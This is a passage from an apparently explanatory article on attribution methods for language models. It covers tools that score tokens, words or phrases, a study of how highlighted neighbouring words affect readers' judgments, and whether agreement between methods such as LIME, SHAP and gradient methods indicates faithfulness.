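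Scoring phrases directly also needs fewer comparisons. Grouping 24 tokens into 15 phrases cuts the possible combinations from almost 17 million to 32,768. But someone has to choose the phrases first, and the result can't show which word inside a phrase was responsible.

### What current tools offer

Few general tools offer phrases as a ready-made unit. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library with ten attribution methods that can score tokens, words or sentences. The library uses words by default because pieces of words can be hard to interpret. According to its *Saliency* documentation page, users can combine token scores by mean, maximum, minimum, sum or "signed max", which keeps the score with the largest magnitude and its sign. The default is the mean, so a word made of two tokens scored +3 and −2 would score +0.5.

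Jourdan and Poché explain in *Interpreto attribution tutorial* that only gradient methods need a rule for combining token scores into word scores, because they always score tokens first. LIME can score words directly, so when it is compared with a gradient method at word level, part of any disagreement could come from the combination rule.

Other tools have different units:

- Amazon's SageMaker Clarify computes SHAP values for tokens, sentences or paragraphs, according to AWS's *ClarifyTextConfig*.
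- Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, add up token scores over words, sentences, paragraphs or units that the user defines with a search pattern. They warn that long segments can look too important, though they saw no major problem in their own examples.
- Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, do offer phrases. Their software uses a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, to cut sentences into phrases, and then alters whole phrases to measure their effect. To save time, it scores sentences first and splits only selected ones. Boyle and colleagues point out that this can miss important words in the parts it doesn't split.

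Syntax can also guide the calculation without changing the unit. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) explains a language model's choice of the next word. It resembles SHAP but tests a word only in combination with words at the same level of the dependency tree or above. It therefore never measures what a noun adds to a text that already contains its modifiers.

SyntaxShap was tested by keeping the top-scoring half of the words and measuring how much probability the model's ten most likely next tokens lost. On Mistral 7B, the loss was 0.50–0.64 across three datasets, compared with 0.58–0.69 for LIME and 0.57–0.71 for random scores. On the smaller GPT-2, removing one word at a time did better than SyntaxShap, with losses of 0.24–0.26 against 0.27–0.36, so the benefit of using syntax evidently depends on the model.

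Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, search for the source of a phrase in a generated answer. For each token of the phrase, they keep the two prompt tokens with the most attention, then pool these tokens across the phrase, much like the any-token rule. This was about as accurate as an earlier method that averaged the model's internal vectors over the phrase. It was more accurate than that method only when they used a dependency tree to add related words. For example, for "one" in "one million dollars", they add the company that earned the money and the year.

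### How readers see a highlighted phrase

Two methods that select the same phrase may still give a reader different impressions, because most tools colour individual words. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the colour of one word changes how important people think the next word is.

The researchers showed crowdworkers 150 Wikipedia sentences and told them that a model was deciding whether each sentence was a fact. Participants rated one randomly chosen word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for its importance to the model. The words' colours were random in the first experiment, which had 64 participants after screening, and came from SHAP scores in the second, which had 36. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 9,489 ratings that accounted for the rated word's own colour, its length and other features.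 They counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if the words were close together in the parse tree and also occurred together unusually often, as in "ice hockey".

In the random experiment, a strongly coloured word made the next word in the same phrase seem more important if that next word had a medium colour (p = 0.038). A strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase had the opposite effect, both on the left (p = 0.002) and on the right (p = 0.049). A right-hand neighbour in the same phrase had no significant effect.

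In the second experiment, only the right-hand neighbour in the same phrase had a significant effect (p = 0.01), and it could raise or lower a word's perceived importance depending on that word's own colour. Jacovi and colleagues think dependencies between neighbouring SHAP scores may explain why this pattern differed from the first experiment's. Together, the experiments are good evidence that neighbours affect a word's perceived importance, but not that they consistently raise or lower it. In both experiments, the word's own colour had a far stronger effect than any neighbour did.

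If the random result applied to "the ships", a dark "the" would make "ships" seem more important, but a dark "ships" would not make "the" seem more important. Readers might then see less difference between the two methods than there is in the token scores. But "the ships" may not be common enough to count as a phrase in this study, and the second experiment did not repeat the effect. A tool meant to highlight the whole phrase could avoid the problem by giving every word in the phrase the same colour.

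### Does agreement show that methods are right?

Kamp and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of faithfulness, since a finding is more likely to be correct if independent methods confirm it. They therefore speculate that Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient were among the less faithful methods in their study.

Suppose two methods each find the most important of 24 tokens 40% of the time, independently of each other, and otherwise choose one of the other 23 at random. Both will be right in 16% of cases, and they will choose the same wrong token in only 1.6%. If they agree, there is a 91% chance that they are right.

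Suppose that both methods choose the final full stop whenever they are wrong. They will still both be right in 16% of cases, but they will agree on the full stop in 36%. The chance that they are right when they agree falls to 31%, below the 40% for either method alone. Agreement is strong evidence that a token is right only if the methods make different mistakes.

Methods with similar designs may share their mistakes. LIME and Partition SHAP, which agree most, both remove words and measure how the output changes, so both could give misleading results for a model that behaves oddly on incomplete sentences. Gradient and removal methods aren't fully independent either. Poché and colleagues describe a gradient as the limit of ever smaller changes to the input. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) analyses several methods as different ways of dividing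 the same Taylor expansion of the model among its inputs.

Methods from different families can also make the same mistake. For example, suppose a model rates a review as negative if it contains "terrible" or "awful". The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 if "terrible" and "awful", respectively, are present and 0 if they are absent, and the output is the smaller of 1 and x₁ + x₂. For a review that contains both words, x₁ + x₂ is 2 and the output is 1.

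- A small change to either input leaves the output at 1, so Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input give both words a score of 0.
- Removing either word also leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives both words 0.
- Shapley values give each word 0.5, because a word raises the output if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second.
- Integrated Gradient × Input also gives each word 0.5, because the output rises along the first half of the path from 0 to the real input.

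Three of the five methods wrongly treat both words as unimportant. They give no score to either word, so comparing phrases instead of tokens would not help. Removing both words at once would reveal the mistake, because the output would fall from 1 to 0.

Gradient × Input missed many planted tokens on BERT, which is a stronger reason to doubt it than its low agreement with other methods. It did better on an LSTM, however.
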